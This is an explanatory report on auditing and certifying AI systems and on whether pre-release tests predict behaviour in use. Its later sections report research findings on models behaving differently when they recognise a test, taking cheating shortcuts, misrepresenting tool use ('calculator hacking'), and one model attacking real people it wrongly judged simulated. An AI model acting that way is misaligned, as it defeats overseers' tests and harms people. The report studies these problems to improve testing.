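Accountants named different levels of assurance long before AI audits existed. ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes two. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, typically beginning "In our opinion". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a problem. Both levels fall under the same international standard, ISAE 3000, according to AAB's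 *What can non-audit assurance do for your business?*

A client can also pay for agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. ICAEW's *Grant payments* does not count this as assurance. A certifier, by contrast, compares an organisation or a product with a published standard and states that it conforms.

In the illustration, the bank could get any of these statements about its assistant:

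| Type of statement | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We asked the 80 questions on the bank's list. The assistant gave the scheduled fee in 78 cases." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the assistant misquotes more than one fee in 2,000." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the assistant misquoted no more than one fee in 2,000 between January and June." |
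| Certification | "The bank's system for managing AI conforms to the standard." |

Limited assurance is the easiest of these to misread. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that it covers a range of comfort levels, all of them meaningful but lower than reasonable assurance. Suppose the bank's auditor reads 60 answers about fees and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 5%, a hundred times the bank's limit. An auditor who had read 5,000 answers could word the conclusion the same way. ICAEW therefore wants auditors to describe their work in plain English, and readers should look for that description before reading the conclusion.

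AAB also warns that limited assurance is unsuitable where the subject requires complex judgements. Fees are simple enough, but deciding whether a reply amounts to financial advice requires such judgement, so the bank would want reasonable assurance for that requirement. This may be hard to get, given EY's doubts about vouching for AI models.

Agreed-upon procedures may be more useful to the bank than they sound. An expert who reads that 78 of 80 answers were right can judge the questions and draw a conclusion. A member of the public probably can't do either, and might take the accountant's letterhead as a sign of approval.

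### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

The best-known AI certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it controls its use of AI. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets the requirements for such a system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December of that year.

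The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether the system works in practice. A separate accreditation body vouches for the certifier's competence.

Suppose the illustrative bank applies for a certificate. In the first stage, the auditor reads a rule that staff must delete an old fee schedule whenever they upload a new one. In the second, the auditor asks for the records of five recent uploads but does not have to question the assistant. If one of the five is the transfer fee change in March, the auditor will find that nobody deleted the old page, and the bank will have to correct the routine that failed. If the auditor picks five others, the bank may get its certificate while the assistant keeps quoting $15.

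AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* accurately describes the company's certificate as independent validation that AWS "is taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" from AI. The certificate is useful to customers because a company with no routine for handling faults will handle them badly. But customers cannot infer from it how often any AWS model fails.

### AIUC-1 and tests of a single agent

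AIUC-1 is a standard meant to fill that gap for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to *What is AIUC-1?* by ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate, the standard has 51 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Joe Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that audits companies against both standards. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. After the company has chosen which agent to certify, it goes through four steps:

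1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent for failures such as invented facts, leaked data, harmful output and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

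| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it certifies** | An organisation's management of AI | A particular agent |
| **Main evidence** | Documents and records | Documents, code, logs and test results |
| **Who tests the agent** | The certifier does not have to | AIUC |
| **Who approves the auditors** | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |

The tests make AIUC-1 the more informative certificate about how an agent behaves. Its weaknesses are mostly in its scope. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The seller decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. If the bank submitted the first version of its assistant, which only answers questions, the certificate would not cover the second version, which can change addresses.

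Zeltser also warns that companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and society with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An agent's maker could earn a certificate in January, change the underlying model in March and still display the certificate after the agent did badly in the April tests.

### KPMG's certificate

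On August 27, 2026, KPMG's US firm announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to receive an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent platform that KPMG built. KPMG (2026) reports that the platform went through "more than 900 technical tests", including tests for invented facts, harmful content and hidden instructions.

KPMG's announcement discloses that an outside organisation attacked the product in several ways and that the result met AIUC's criteria, which is considerably more than most companies disclose about their internal tools. But KPMG does not report how many tests the platform failed, how serious the failures were or how many failures AIUC would have accepted. It also does not state which version of the platform was tested or which tools the platform could use during the tests.

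The 900 tests had to cover many risks. If AIUC had divided them equally among the standard's six headings, each would have had 150. Even if every test had been independent and the platform had passed them all, the true failure rate under each heading could have been as high as about 2% on similar tests.

The count is also hard to compare with others. Sensiba says an agent must face "thousands of adversarial prompts" before it gets a certificate. The two figures need not conflict, since one test may contain several prompts. But a buyer who compares certificates by test count could easily be comparing different things.

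The certificate covers only one platform, not the other AI tools that KPMG's staff use. It also provides no evidence of how well KPMG tests its clients' systems, a service the firm has sold since 2025.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

The longest record of compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, where *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but employers generally do not have to provide one.

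The auditor has to calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, along with the impact ratios described earlier. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The required audit is narrow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring decision, and largely let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, adds criteria for the company's governance and how it assesses risks.

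The best evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (2024). About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for the study and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the first six months, which probably includes many of the same audits.

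These figures do not prove that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to rank applicants. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight and divides the rest equally between an interview and a written test, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Job seekers and other outsiders cannot see these weights, so when they find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance."

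The published audits are probably not typical. Nearly all reported impact ratios above the four-fifths mark of 0.8. The tools may have produced results that similar across groups, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to keep it private. A discrimination case could cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

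An agency that checked thoroughly could reduce this temptation, but New York's apparently did not. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, yet 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32.

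The Comptroller's staff did not establish that all 17 potential violations actually broke the law. If they did, the department had missed at least 16 of them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

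New York's experience shows that a legal duty to commission an audit can produce very few public audits if employers decide for themselves whether the duty applies. It does not show whether audits make hiring fairer, because nobody knows how many employers use the tools or what the unpublished results are.

### The White House accord

The newest commitments concern the companies that build the most capable models. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Of the three large cloud providers whose testing earlier sections describe, only Google signed.

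Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and models that break into systems they should not access.

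The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On December 3, the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
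| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have the board's independent committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the published commitments do not require the companies to release the results. Auditors need criteria, but the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company could reasonably use that month to get its auditor's advice on the standards, and the auditor would then be judging controls against rules it had helped write.

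The auditor's role is unclear too. In September the companies promised an outside assessment of whether their controls work. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a model's safety from day to day is one of the controls, so somebody else would have to audit it.

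These gaps may close, because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. For now, two companies could both keep the promise even if one's audits were much less thorough than the other's.

### The European Union's dates

European law is binding, but its main rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the date by 16 months.

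The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. High-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. A system on the market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies some reason to release early and then change little.

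Even after these dates, most stand-alone high-risk systems will not need an outside audit. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a hiring or credit system assesses its own compliance, and outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems. If the illustrative bank operated in the EU, its model for predicting loan defaults would probably count as high-risk, but an assistant that quotes fees probably would not.

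A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large online platforms to be audited for compliance with its rules. An ordinary bank's website is far too small to fall under this requirement.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In almost all of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client to one that reports fewer. Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Companies pay the agencies that rate them, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, a widely used report on technology companies' controls.

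The pressure grows when the auditor also sells the client other services. Suppose a consultancy earns $2 million for building the example bank's assistant and hopes to earn another $2 million for the next version. The bank then offers it $100,000 to audit the assistant. With an unfavourable report, the firm would be criticising its own work and risking a contract worth twenty times the audit fee. The individual auditors may be scrupulous, but a customer reading their report has no way to know.

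AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates, sells the insurance and accredits the auditors. The security researcher Zack Korman argues, as Zeltser reports, that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

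The founders' reply is partly convincing, and few other certifiers could make the same argument. But it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and losses that the policy covers. If an agent gives thousands of customers slightly wrong advice and none of them files a claim, the insurer loses nothing. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how much it has paid out on those that passed.

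At KPMG, these roles already overlap. The firm sells AI assurance, now holds AIUC's certificate and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder also spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". None of this is improper, but a client that later hires KPMG for work on AIUC-1 should ask about these ties.

### The auditors' case for rules

Some of the strongest calls for rules come from audit firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limits and important findings. Patrick Sullivan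 of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals.

Both firms would benefit from such rules. Schellman describes itself as the first certifier that the US accreditation body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. If the government required accreditation, Schellman would already have some of it, while newcomers would still need to get it. The accountants' professional bodies also have an interest. They call their profession ideally placed to meet the demand for AI assurance in a joint report described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*.

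The argument is still good, because a buyer who cannot tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one will tend to choose the cheaper one. The argument also applies to Schellman's own business. Desai writes that if a firm helped design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". In the AIUC-1 process that Sigman describes, AIUC helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the result. A separate auditor reviews the evidence, but much of that evidence comes from AIUC.

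There is also a reasonable case for letting companies choose their auditors. A developer knows which skills an audit of its product requires and can share code and trade secrets under a contract it has negotiated. It can also start immediately, while a government would first have to find and pay scarce experts. Public control doesn't guarantee a careful check either, as the department in New York showed. Companies also have a reason to want audits that people believe. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence at the signing of the accord. Finally, methods for auditing AI are new, so a single official method might entrench today's mistakes.

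These advantages mostly concern choosing a competent firm, and a company can keep them while giving up some control over the result. In the illustration, the bank's board committee could appoint the auditor for three years, so that one unfavourable report would not end the contract. It could bar the firm from building or advising on the assistant during that time. It could also agree in advance to publish the scope and conclusion, whatever the auditor finds. The bank would still pay the auditor, but the head of digital banking could no longer replace one who caused trouble.

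Accreditation would help with competence more than with this pressure, since an accredited firm still wants to keep its clients. Desai adds that an expensive process could exclude small developers. A start-up with one simple product should not need the same audit as a company that trains frontier models.

### Deloitte's refund

An independent firm can still do careless work. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it to review a welfare compliance system. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work and disclosed this in a corrected version.

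The case concerns Deloitte's checks on its own writing, not how well it tests clients' AI systems, which is different work and probably involves different staff. But consultancies also write audit reports, perhaps with AI, and a client will find it hard to verify every statement in one. The illustrative bank could ask its auditor who compares the final report with the evidence. It could also pick ten statements from the draft and ask to see the test records that support them.

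## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A company tests an application to find serious failures before its customers do. The catch rate measures how well this works, as the share of all serious failures found before or after release that the company found before release. Suppose the illustrative bank's testers found 24 serious failures before launch, and staff and customers found six more over the next year. The catch rate would be 24 out of 30, or 80%.

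### Why companies rarely know their catch rate

The catch rate depends on how hard anyone looks for failures after release. If the bank had stopped reading conversations and made its complaints form hard to find, it might have learned of only one later failure, and its catch rate would have been 96%. The rate also tends to fall over time as more failures are found, so a product released last month can look better than one released two years ago.

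The company also has to decide whether to count failures caused by changes made after testing. The bank's assistant became more likely to give financial advice in August, when the provider replaced the model. Testers could not have found that failure in May, so counting it against them would be unfair. But leaving it out would hide the harm to customers who paid an early repayment charge. The bank could report the rate with and without such failures.

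Outsiders usually can't work out the rate of serious failures. Microsoft, for example, publishes the number of its red-team operations and the number of submissions to its security response centre, but neither is a count of distinct serious failures.

Some failures appear only when real people use a product. In the OpenAI article *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) accepts that even extensive testing will miss some of them. Sheahan's remedy is to have a model look for signs of trouble in users' responses. At the bank, a customer who replies "that's not what your website says" has probably found a failure, even if they don't make a complaint.

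### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can estimate its catch rate before release from the overlap between two teams' findings, using the method described earlier for two outside firms. Suppose the bank's first team finds 20 serious failures and its second finds 15, including six that the first team also found. The second team found 30% of the failures on the first team's list. If its 15 findings are also 30% of all the serious failures that exist, the total is 50.

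Together the teams found 29 different failures (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain. The teams found 58% of the estimated total, compared with 40% for the first team alone.

The estimate is rough because the lists share only six failures. With five shared failures the total would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 47, with a 95% range from the 29 already on the lists to about 67. The bank has probably missed some serious failures, but it can't conclude that the number is 21.

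The estimate is too low when some failures are easier to find than others, and the error can be large. An application might have 10 obvious failures, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 60 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would find about 15 failures, and about nine would be on both lists. The method would put the total at about 26 instead of 70, so the bank would believe that about five failures remained to be found when the real number was about 49.

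Teams that use the same tools or have the same training also tend to find the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation also leaves out failures that neither team could have found, such as those that depend on a customer's home life.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team looks for harmful content and the other for wrong facts, they will share few findings however thorough they are. The same happens if engineers fix the first team's findings before the second team starts, or if the teams describe the same fault differently and nobody notices. False alarms also inflate the total, because the other team is unlikely to repeat them. The bank can avoid most of these errors by giving both teams the same instructions and the same frozen copy, and by having an engineer match the findings by cause. The errors that remain would mostly make the estimate of 21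 too low.

### NIST's three tests of the same applications

Another way to check a test is to compare it with a different kind of test on the same application. NIST did this in its ARIA pilot and published the results in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and seven annotators labelled 508 conversations with these applications.

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice of three harmless tasks for the applications, which stood in for more serious ones. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode. This stood in for guarding dangerous information, such as facts about biological materials. Meal Planner tested whether an application could adapt to different people's diets, and Pathfinder tested whether it would confidently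 invent facts about travel.

Applications went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, ordinary people used it for a realistic task, such as planning a trip. NIST (2025) scored the results from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk, and published three examples:

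| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task. But even for a single application, scores differed between tests. The model-testing scores alone would have led readers to expect less trouble in the field from A and B than NIST found, and more from C.

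Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The red-teaming and field-testing scores average the annotators' labels with the testers' own answers to a questionnaire, while a script has no opinions to add. The annotators also answered more questions about some kinds of test than about others. Five questions are common to all three, and averaging only those gives a fairer comparison:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
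|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The scripted test scores are still too low for applications A and B and far too high for C. However, B's field score falls sharply, because it was high due to dissatisfied users, not the annotators' labels.

The Pathfinder script had five prompts. The TV Spoilers script had three, all about the series *Friends*, and the Meal Planner script had eight, all about the same Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs. One included the request "the more raw, the better". An application that handled this one meal badly would get a low score, even if it did well with everything that field testers wanted to cook.

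Schwartz and colleagues deliberately kept the script short because they assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly. They planned it only as a quick check that each application worked as claimed. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a handful of prompts predicts behaviour in use poorly, but it provides little evidence about a script of several thousand.

The annotators' labels are uncertain too. In 964 initial judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in 111. The field testers were also following NIST's instructions, and someone asked to plan a trip may check the answer less carefully than someone about to pay for one.

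### A medical trial with real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led by University of Oxford researchers, of what happens when people use a model that does well on its own. In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK were given descriptions of medical problems and had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

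When given the same cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used those models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

Both participants and the model contributed to the failures. Participants often left out important symptoms, much as Copilot Health's developers expected users with a sore calf to do. In other conversations, the model suggested a relevant condition among several others, and the participant did not pick it. A test that supplies a complete description of the symptoms and grades the model's reply detects neither problem.

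Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but those simulated conversations did not predict how well real people would do. Companies that test with simulated customers, as Google Cloud's tools allow, should therefore compare some of the results with real conversations. A simulated customer of the example bank asks what it costs to send $500 to a bank in Manila, but a real one may ask "how much to send money home" without giving the country, currency or amount.

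The participants were acting out someone else's illness, so people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Neither point justifies relying on the original test, because its results did not indicate the gap.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals met the same problem earlier with predictive models. Epic, a maker of medical records software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

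*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how the model performed on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was only 0.63. It missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Later research on the original version suggested another reason why test results could make it look better than it was. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for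 sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

The model had apparently been detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its predictions were often right but came too late to give anyone new information. A bank that buys a fraud-detection model could make the same check by counting only the scores produced before staff flagged the account.

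### Forecasts from real conversations

Since real users behave differently from test scripts, a developer can use their past conversations as the test. OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025. The fuller account comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. The method has four steps:

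1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated grader count each kind of failure in the replies. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The test is unusual because, in the last step, the developer finds out whether its forecasts were right. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of failure, including sexual content and deceiving users about tools. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

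In 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts from replayed conversations predicted the right direction 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, did so only seven times, about what chance would give. The difficult prompts can still reveal how a model fails under pressure, but a better score on them was little evidence that users would see fewer failures.

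The researchers also compared their forecasts with the simplest possible one, which assumed that every failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The forecasts from replayed conversations were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but were not more accurate overall, because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave the closer forecast for eight. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the method is still useful as a warning.

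The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real system.

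Real use is harder to copy accurately for agents, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to send real emails or change real files. OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses, then had a third model pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated. At first, the third model picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

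Replaying conversations does not help much with very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. New features also bring new kinds of use that old conversations can't contain. For example, the illustrative bank's first assistant could not change addresses, so its logs would hold few realistic address-change requests for testing the second version.

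The forecasts by Williams and colleagues also exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use by other companies' software through the API. A bank that pays to use an OpenAI model would be outside the sample, so it can't rely on these failure rates, but it can use the same method. Before a model change, the bank could replay 5,000 old conversations, record the failure rate it expects and check the forecast a month later. After a few such changes, it would know how far to trust its own tests.

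Outside testers rarely have a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried to forecast failure rates from public ones. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of a chatbot. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for failures related to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete, as for other failures. An outside firm could therefore use public conversations to predict roughly how a chatbot will behave, but not how an agent will.

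### Models that recognise a test

Test results may also mislead because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested (which researchers call evaluation awareness) and act differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. The clues were often simple, such as a question worded like an exam question. These results show that the model can identify tests when asked, but not whether it did so during the original task.

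The best recent evidence on whether test results predict behaviour in use comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduces the findings, which were published on December 2, 2026. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

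Other models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). A model may recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A tester who searches the model's replies for the word "test" will therefore miss most cases.

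### Which way the results are wrong

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition matters less than how often the behaviour changes and whether it changes for better or worse.

Models may behave better when they think they are being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result "very tentative" because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single artificial task.

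In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in a broader comparison of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. On this evidence, a company that relied on the tests would have thought its agents less safe than they were.

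Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's purpose changed them substantially. True and false statements of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence revealed that the test was about behaviour.

Suppose a tester asks the bank's second assistant to change a customer's address, and a warning appears that the customer has failed an identity check. The assistant may ignore the warning if it takes the request as a test of whether it can finish the job, or stop if it takes it as a test of caution. The bank can learn little from either result about what the assistant will do when it is not trying to guess the tester's purpose.

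A model that wrongly believes a situation is simulated can also do real harm. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in a simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was fake.

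Anthropic's automated review of its own tests found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by its model Mythos 5.2 in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because the tests understate the real risk if the model was more careful in those cases and overstate it if the model was more reckless.

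### How much this matters to an ordinary business

Whether the model recognises a test hardly affects most of the example bank's failures. If the search program returns last year's fee schedule, the assistant will quote $15 even if it suspects a test. Suspecting a test also won't stop it from misunderstanding a customer's question. Test questions that are too tidy, as in the medical trial, are a bigger risk to the bank.

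Evaluation awareness matters more when a model is able to do the right thing but may not do it. An agent might verify a customer's identity when the record belongs to "Test Customer" of 1 Example Street, but skip the step for a real customer. Companies that let agents move money, change records or write software should take this seriously, especially if they use the most capable models, since most of this evidence is about those models.

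The bank could check for this with little extra work. It could replace obvious test names with realistic invented ones, then run the same 500 tasks with and without a sentence saying that the task is a test. It could then run them again with a sentence that names the test's purpose. If the agent skips the identity check in 1% of runs without the added sentences and in 0.2% with them, it is safer to plan around the 1% figure. However, with 500 tasks, that is five failures against one, so the difference could be due to chance.

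Comparing test results with live ones is a more direct check, and it works whatever the cause of the gap. The bank already grades a sample of real conversations. If the assistant fails on 1% of loan questions in testing and 2% in use, the tests are too easy, and the bank should add some of the real failures to them. Detecting that difference takes about 2,300 loan questions from each source, graded the same way, according to the calculation used for live monitoring.

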